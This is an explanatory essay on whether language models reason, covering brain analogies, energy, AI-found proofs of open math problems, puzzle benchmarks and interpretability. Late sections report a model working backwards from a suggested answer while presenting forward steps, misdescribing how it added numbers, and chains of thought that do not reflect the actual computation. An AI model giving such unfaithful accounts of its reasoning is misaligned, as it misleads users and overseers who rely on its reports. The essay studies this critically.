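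These are good reasons to think that nobody could turn a brain into silicon without changing it, but reasoning may not need every detail of the brain. Coffee blocks receptors for adenosine, which forms when ATP breaks down, and people can reason both before and after drinking it. This change is small compared with replacing a brain, but it shows that some of the chemistry can vary without ending reasoning. Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about machines that reproduce very specific abilities under restricted conditions. She warns only against arguing that because the same answer can be spoken or shown on a screen, the process behind it could also take any form.

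At most, the thought experiment shows that being made of silicon doesn't rule out reasoning. It doesn't show that language models reason, because a brain made of chips would keep the organisation of a human brain, which no language model has.

### What a computer model leaves out

Others object to calling the brain a computer at all. Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who trained as a neuroscientist, thinks that researchers often mistake a useful simplification for the thing itself. Stellar Moments' *The Brain Isn't a Computer, and That Matters More Than You Think* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview with her, gives her example of reflex theory. A century ago, many scientists treated the nervous system as a set of links between stimulus and response. The theory produced discoveries but led them to overlook much of what the nervous system does. Chirimuuta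 accepts that computer models of the brain are useful, but points out that modelling the weather on a computer doesn't make the weather a computer.

In 2019, the neuroscientist Romain Brette made a related criticism of the idea of a neural code. Suppose a neuron fires faster when a sound comes from the left. A researcher might say that its firing rate encodes the sound's direction. But the neuron may also fire faster when the sound is louder, so the rate indicates the direction only when the loudness is known. The researcher knows the loudness because they set the volume, but the rest of the brain might not have that information. Brette argued that we should think of spikes mainly as events that affect other cells, and that talk of codes leaves out these effects.

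If they are right, defenders can't support the positive version by saying that brains and language models both run computations, but it remains open whether a machine can reason by computing. Chirimuuta doubts that a language model understands as we do, and thinks that a robot would need something like a living thing's precarious existence before we could sensibly talk about its understanding, though she doesn't say that AI is impossible. Her requirement is stronger than Seth's or Godfrey-Smith's, but it is about understanding. A critic would still have to show that all reasoning depends on that kind of understanding.

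### Twenty watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly as much as a dim light bulb. Chirimuuta says that artificial networks use vastly more, but the comparison depends on what we count. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for about 7,300 years. Answering a question takes far less. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, which would run a brain for

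0.24 / 20 = 0.012 hours, or about 43 seconds

Someone who spends ten minutes writing the same answer as a model uses about 3.3 watt-hours in the brain alone. A model uses much more energy on a long chain of thought than on a typical prompt. The per-prompt figure also leaves out training, but developers train a model once and then use it to answer questions from millions of people.

Engineers can often remove 90% of the connections in a trained network without stopping it from working, so Tim Scarfe, who was interviewing Chirimuuta, wondered whether most of the brain's biological detail is equally dispensable. Chirimuuta replied, citing the brain's efficiency, that evolution would probably have got rid of such detail if it were only a burden. This is a reasonable argument that the detail helps brains work as they do, and perhaps that it helps them use little energy.

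The argument from metabolism doesn't claim that reasoning must use little energy. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on how much electricity it took to reach it. ENIAC, a room-sized computer of the 1940s, used about 150 kilowatts to do sums that a pocket calculator can do on a tiny battery, and both got them right. Energy use can still be a clue to method, since a system that tries every possibility will generally use more than one that goes straight to the promising ones. But wasteful hardware could also explain high energy use, so we would have to look at the method itself.

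Geoffrey Hinton has suggested one reason why brains use so little energy. Ordinary software is separate from the hardware it runs on, so if a computer breaks, engineers can load the same weights onto another and get the same model. Hinton called this immortal computation in 2022. It uses a lot of power, partly because the hardware has to keep every bit exact. He contrasted it with mortal computation, in which a system learns to use the quirks of its own hardware. Such a system could run on much less power, but what it had learned would be useless on any other machine and would be lost when the hardware failed.

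Seth gives an early example from the engineer Adrian Thompson, who used a process modelled on evolution to design circuits on reprogrammable chips. Some of the circuits worked only at certain room temperatures, so Thompson tried evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures.

Seth argues that if the brain's computations are mortal, we can't assume that a digital computer could carry them out and be conscious. In 2023 Hinton drew a different lesson, that digital intelligence might overtake ours. One reason he gave is that many copies of a digital model can learn from different material and then pool what they have learned by sharing changes to their weights, which people can't do.

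People can teach one another long division even though they can't copy their synapses into one another's heads. The pupil's brain uses different connections from the teacher's and gets the same answers. So the steps of an argument aren't tied to a particular brain's tissue, even if each brain's way of reasoning is.

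## Evidence of machine reasoning that does not depend on the brain

If the steps of an argument aren't tied to any particular tissue, researchers can look for those steps in a machine without comparing it to a brain. However, a model can pass many ordinary tests from memory. *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, a survey of the evidence from the time of GPT-4, describes a check by Horace He in which GPT-4 solved all ten programming challenges published before its training data ended and none of ten published afterwards. Problems that nobody has solved are especially useful for testing reasoning, because a model can't have memorised their solutions.

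### Points at distance one

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking a grid so that a longer distance within it became the unit. The number 5 is 1² + 2², so a point in the middle of a grid has eight others at distance √5, once we allow for signs and order. The number 65 = 5 × 13 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², which gives 16 neighbours at distance √65. Multiplying by 17 as well gives 32. Each new prime of the right kind doubles the number of neighbours, but it also lengthens the distance, so the grid has to be larger. The result is about

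n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, the exponent sinks back towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its general-purpose reasoning models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Researchers were testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. Nine mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof, with their comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

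Erdős's grid can be seen as a number system, the Gaussian integers, in which the point (a, b) is the number a + bi and i is the square root of −1. The new proof uses an endless series of larger systems:

1. In each system, every number has f coordinates, and each coordinate is a point on a plane. Together the numbers form a regular lattice in a space made of f planes.
2. The lattice contains a great many numbers whose coordinates all lie exactly one unit from the centre of their planes. We can call these unit steps.
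3. Take all the lattice points in a bounded region. Adding a unit step to a point well inside the region leads to another point in it.
4. Keep only one coordinate of each point. This flattens the region onto a single plane without any two points landing in the same place, and points that were a unit step apart are now at distance 1.

The number of points is at most aᶠ and the number of pairs is at least bᶠ, where b is larger than a and neither depends on f. If a were 100 and b were 110, the exponent would be log 110 / log 100, or about 1.02, however large f became. In the mathematicians' version, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is still enough to refute the conjecture. Will Sawin has since raised the excess to 0.014.

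### Why people had missed it

Most of the ingredients had already been published. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that suitable series of number systems exist, and the argument for finding many unit steps resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for another purpose. Erdős had kept the number system fixed and let the set of primes grow. According to Alon and colleagues, the novelty was to fix the set of primes and let the size of the number system grow instead.

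Sawin explains that this was hard to see because trying Erdős's method in any one larger system gives exactly his old bound again, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from systems of limited size. He had considered letting the size increase, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Thomas Bloom adds that most people working on the problem were trying to prove Erdős right, and that few of them knew the relevant number theory.

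The mathematicians disagreed about how much credit the model deserved. Arul Shankar read its chain of thought and saw that it tried a wide range of ideas quickly, mostly for counterexamples, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. He concluded that current models can have original, ingenious ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood thought that the same experts would have found the counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new.

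Timothy Gowers suggested measuring the difficulty of a proof by how much information an expert would need in hints to reconstruct it, with surprising hints counting for more. The first hint here would be "look for a counterexample", and a later one might be to try number systems of increasing size. Gowers guessed that the list would be fairly short, and shorter than the list for the best human work on a related problem. He had misheard the news and thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample instead, since he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and getting lucky.

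### From one proof to hundreds

Luck became a much less plausible explanation in October, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the problems were solved completely and another 27% in special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. The average problem took about three hours of ordinary computing, which they estimate very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. That is far too few tokens to try even a tiny fraction of the possible arguments of that length.

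One of the papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the "zeros" of a function that governs the spacing of prime numbers all lie on one line. Mathematicians had never excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width beside that line. The model excluded them from a quarter of the region in question. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the hypothesis on November 20.

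djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 together. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Gowers's hunch in May, that models had an advantage mainly in one style of problem, doesn't fit these figures. He had also bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected, and this turned out to be right.

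Wood had warned that a single success hides all the times a model offered a wrong proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* makes a similar point by calling the early results an "existence proof", which shows that AI can make important contributions but not how often. The October release gives a rough success rate of 9%, since OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and got results on 372. Within days, OpenAI also withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Almost everyone, including most mathematicians, would solve none of these problems, so failing to solve them doesn't show that someone is unable to reason, and only successes count as evidence.

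### What a checked proof rules out

Many of these proofs are written in Lean, a programming language for stating mathematics so explicitly that a small program can check every step. If the check succeeds, the conclusion follows from the starting assumptions.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, and what the proof assumes. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the unit distance proof that is 14,831 lines long and assumes two older theorems, which the researchers compared by hand with the original papers. The formal statement of the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis is only nine lines long and uses the standard Lean definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for a mistake in it.

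A model that produces a correct proof of an open problem can't have copied the answer, because none existed. The proof is also strong evidence against the idea that the model produces text that merely looks like an argument, because a likely-sounding step is often wrong, and a single wrong step can ruin a long proof.

The proof doesn't rule out reuse of known methods, and the mathematicians found plenty of it. But mathematicians reuse methods too, and if applying a known method to a new problem isn't reasoning, much of their own work isn't reasoning either. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. His own is to replace a certain kind of geometric space with an object from another field, and he was stunned to find that OpenAI's model had used it to solve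 two quite unrelated problems.

These results strongly support the claim that models reason in Kempt and Lavie's behavioural sense, which concerns only what a system can do. They don't show that models meet Boghossian's condition, because a valid proof doesn't show whether its author took the premises to support the conclusion. They also don't show that the ability is general. Someone could be brilliant at number theory and unreliable at simpler things, and language models have often seemed that way.

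### Towers and river crossings

The best-known evidence of unreliability comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. The team chose four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and taking pairs of people across a river in a small boat.

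The team compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with their ordinary counterparts. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds of model failed every time. As the reasoning models approached that size, they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving a model the algorithm for solving a puzzle didn't help.

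Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise. Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote. Its most damaging point was that the models had received a zero on some river puzzles that have no solution. Under the rules, six or more pairs cannot all get across in a boat that holds three.

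Lawsen's explanation of the Hanoi results is less convincing. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a solution for 13 disks wouldn't fit into the 64,000 tokens the models were allowed. But most models failed before they reached nine disks, which takes 511 moves and only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen suggests that the models were choosing to stop early, and cites an output in which a model wrote that it was leaving out the rest to keep the answer short. Stopping early may account for some of the failures.

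Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, and nearly all of the few attempts succeeded. But this program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could easily have remembered it. The result shows that the models had access to the method, but doesn't show that they could have worked it out.

Carrying out a long procedure without error is a different skill from finding the procedure. A person who makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would complete the 1,023 moves of the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error only about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³), but we wouldn't say that person couldn't reason. However, people can usually notice a mistake and go back, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found that on the hardest puzzles the models settled on an early wrong attempt and didn't recover.

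The models in the study are long out of date. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Bubeck attributes the collapse to a quirk in the training of older models and says that those since GPT-5.5 don't have it. He adds that it would be interesting to revisit the results, so this is an insider's judgement, not a new experimental result. The proofs of 2026 show that newer models can sustain a coherent argument for much longer than the Hanoi results suggested, but not that they can follow a tedious algorithm for thousands of moves. Tal Linzen, whose laboratory got results similar to Apple's, still wants an AI system to be able to do that, "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not".

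### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can also pass a test by a method the test's designers didn't intend. In 2025 Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues studied this with visual puzzles in which a few examples show how one grid of coloured squares turns into another. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Suppose the intended rule is to keep the tallest shape, and in every example the tallest shape also has the most squares. A solver that keeps the shape with the most squares will get every example right, but will go wrong on a new grid where a short, wide shape has more squares than the tallest one.

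The researchers therefore asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the grids were given as text, the best models matched human accuracy, but their rules relied on such shortcuts much more often than people's did. When the grids were given as pictures, the models' accuracy fell sharply, but they often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Judged by accuracy alone, the models had looked better than they were on text and worse than they were on pictures.

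This difference between those models and people counts against the models on any account of reasoning that requires grasping a problem's abstract structure. But it is not evidence that they don't reason at all, because a rule that fits every example is a reasonable hypothesis even if it isn't the intended one.

### The same question four times

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of an image have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter is in each word of a neon sign. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers put each question to a model several times.

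The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer every variant of a question correctly on repeated tries, and the weakest models did far worse. Critics who doubt that models reason can point out that someone who understands a question should still be able to answer it when a few details change.

But even a model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The top models also answered at least some tries correctly in every family, so they had the ability each time but didn't use it consistently. Of the wrong answers, 73% were in visual perception. Miscounting mugs in a photograph is a failure to see what is there, and reasoning for longer did much less to correct these errors than errors on text. Kelly and colleagues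 also built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the scores measure performance at known weak spots.

People wouldn't get a perfect score on the exam either. The researchers chose tasks that most people can do, not tasks that everyone does correctly every time, and in Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment people often went wrong on very short problems. The exam is weak evidence about whether models can reason. It does give good reason to think they are less dependable than their best results suggest, which should worry anyone who wants to use them without supervision.

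### Following an answer through the network

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by looking at how a model arrives at an answer. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They trained a second network to represent the model's activity as "features", each of which responds mainly to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". They then traced which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer, a method they call circuit tracing.

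The researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found that the features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which then combined with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. To test this, they replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". With features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople". The model also used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin alongside the two-step method.

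In another experiment, the model completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Although it was trained to predict the next token, the model had evidently learned to prepare for a token several words away.

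The model added 36 and 59 in a way that nobody teaches. One group of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together the two groups gave 95. The last-digit features also became active in texts that didn't mention addition, where the model needed the same sum to predict a date.

The Dallas experiment fits Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of inference better than any other direct evidence. The model reached an intermediate conclusion that it never wrote down, and when researchers replaced that conclusion with another place, the answer changed to match, whichever place they chose. As a sceptic could point out, the model simply looked up two facts in turn, but it used the result of the first lookup as the question for the second, which is also what a person does with this problem. Scientists can't replace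 Texas with California in a human brain, so in this respect the evidence about the machine is more direct than any they have about people.

However, the examples are simple, and the researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. No one has traced a research-level proof this way. The circuits show that a language model does some reasoning, in a modest sense, but not how much of its behaviour depends on that reasoning.

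### Whether the written steps matter

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1. This explanation came from what people write about addition, not from its own calculation. In another test, they gave the model a calculation that was too hard for it and a suggested answer. The model worked backwards from that answer to find an intermediate value that would lead to it, then presented the steps as if it had calculated forwards.

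If a model's account of its own steps can be wrong, its chain of thought may not show how it reached its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it does. Quanta Magazine describes several findings that cast doubt on faithfulness:

- In 2025 the laboratory of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, replaced correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones on a formal reasoning task, and the model did just as well.
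- Models trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones and still reached the right answer.
- A group at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps in some open reasoning models had little effect on the answer. Removing half of them barely reduced accuracy.

A 2024 experiment that used strings of dots in place of words showed that extra tokens can help a model even when they have no meaning, which is consistent with theory.

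These findings are strong evidence against reading a chain of thought as a record of a model's thinking, but weaker evidence that the model isn't reasoning. The experiment with irrelevant steps used small networks trained specifically to find paths through mazes, and a network might learn to find paths internally while writing whatever its training required. The finding that up to 60% of the steps made little difference still leaves at least 40% that made more. A mathematician's rough notes also contain many false starts and repetitions, so you could throw away half the notes without damaging the proof.

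People also misreport how they think. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. If a false explanation showed that no reasoning had taken place, it would count against people as well as machines. An unfaithful chain of thought is a more serious problem for Brandom's account, which requires a speaker to be able to defend its claims. Reasons that played no part in producing an answer can still be good reasons, but a listener can't rely on the speaker to change the answer when one of them turns out to be false.

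### Retrieval or reasoning

Kambhampati has a theory that would explain why meaningless steps can help. He thinks that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training data, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but nearer to pattern matching. Writing out steps makes the right text more likely to come next, and the content of the steps hardly matters, much as mumbling almost anything to yourself may jog your memory. He argues that models have improved most at mathematics and programming because a program can check the results, so training can reward whatever happens to work. The model then assembles a plausible answer from the many examples it has absorbed. On this view, performance on Apple's puzzles collapsed when the puzzles went beyond what the model's training had prepared it for.

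Bubeck rejects this. He told Quanta Magazine that the unit distance model "is reasoning like a human would", without any help from Lean, and that anyone could read its published chain of thought to see this. But OpenAI published a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Even the original chain of thought would be poor evidence of human-like reasoning, since the model learned to write from people.

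Kambhampati is right to ask for a theory of how the models work, and his own covers both their successes and their oddities. Its weakness is that "approximate retrieval" can mean so many things. Ordinary retrieval can't produce a proof that doesn't exist yet. If approximate retrieval can select theorems from distant fields, adapt them to a new problem and join them into a long argument without a gap, it does most of what people mean by reasoning in mathematics. Checking by a program during training explains why a model gets better at this, as a teacher's marking explains a pupil's progress, but it doesn't explain how either of them solves a new problem when nobody is there to mark it.

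The two views could still lead to different predictions. If a model retrieves whole stretches of argument, its success should depend heavily on how closely a problem resembles its training data, even when the logic is easy. If it draws each conclusion from the earlier ones, changing an intermediate result inside the network should change everything that depends on it, as happened with Texas. Researchers have run that second test on short questions and could try longer ones as their methods improve.

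Bubeck finds it more productive to talk about what the models can do than about how they do it. In mathematics that is often reasonable, because a checked proof is correct however the model found it. Mitchell accepts judging by results for tools such as AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which works although nobody knows exactly what associations it relies on. But she also wants "the right answer for the right reason", because for most questions there is no program that can check the answer. If a model's answer is that a patient's rash is harmless because it isn't spreading, the doctor needs to know whether the model would also have called a spreading rash harmless.
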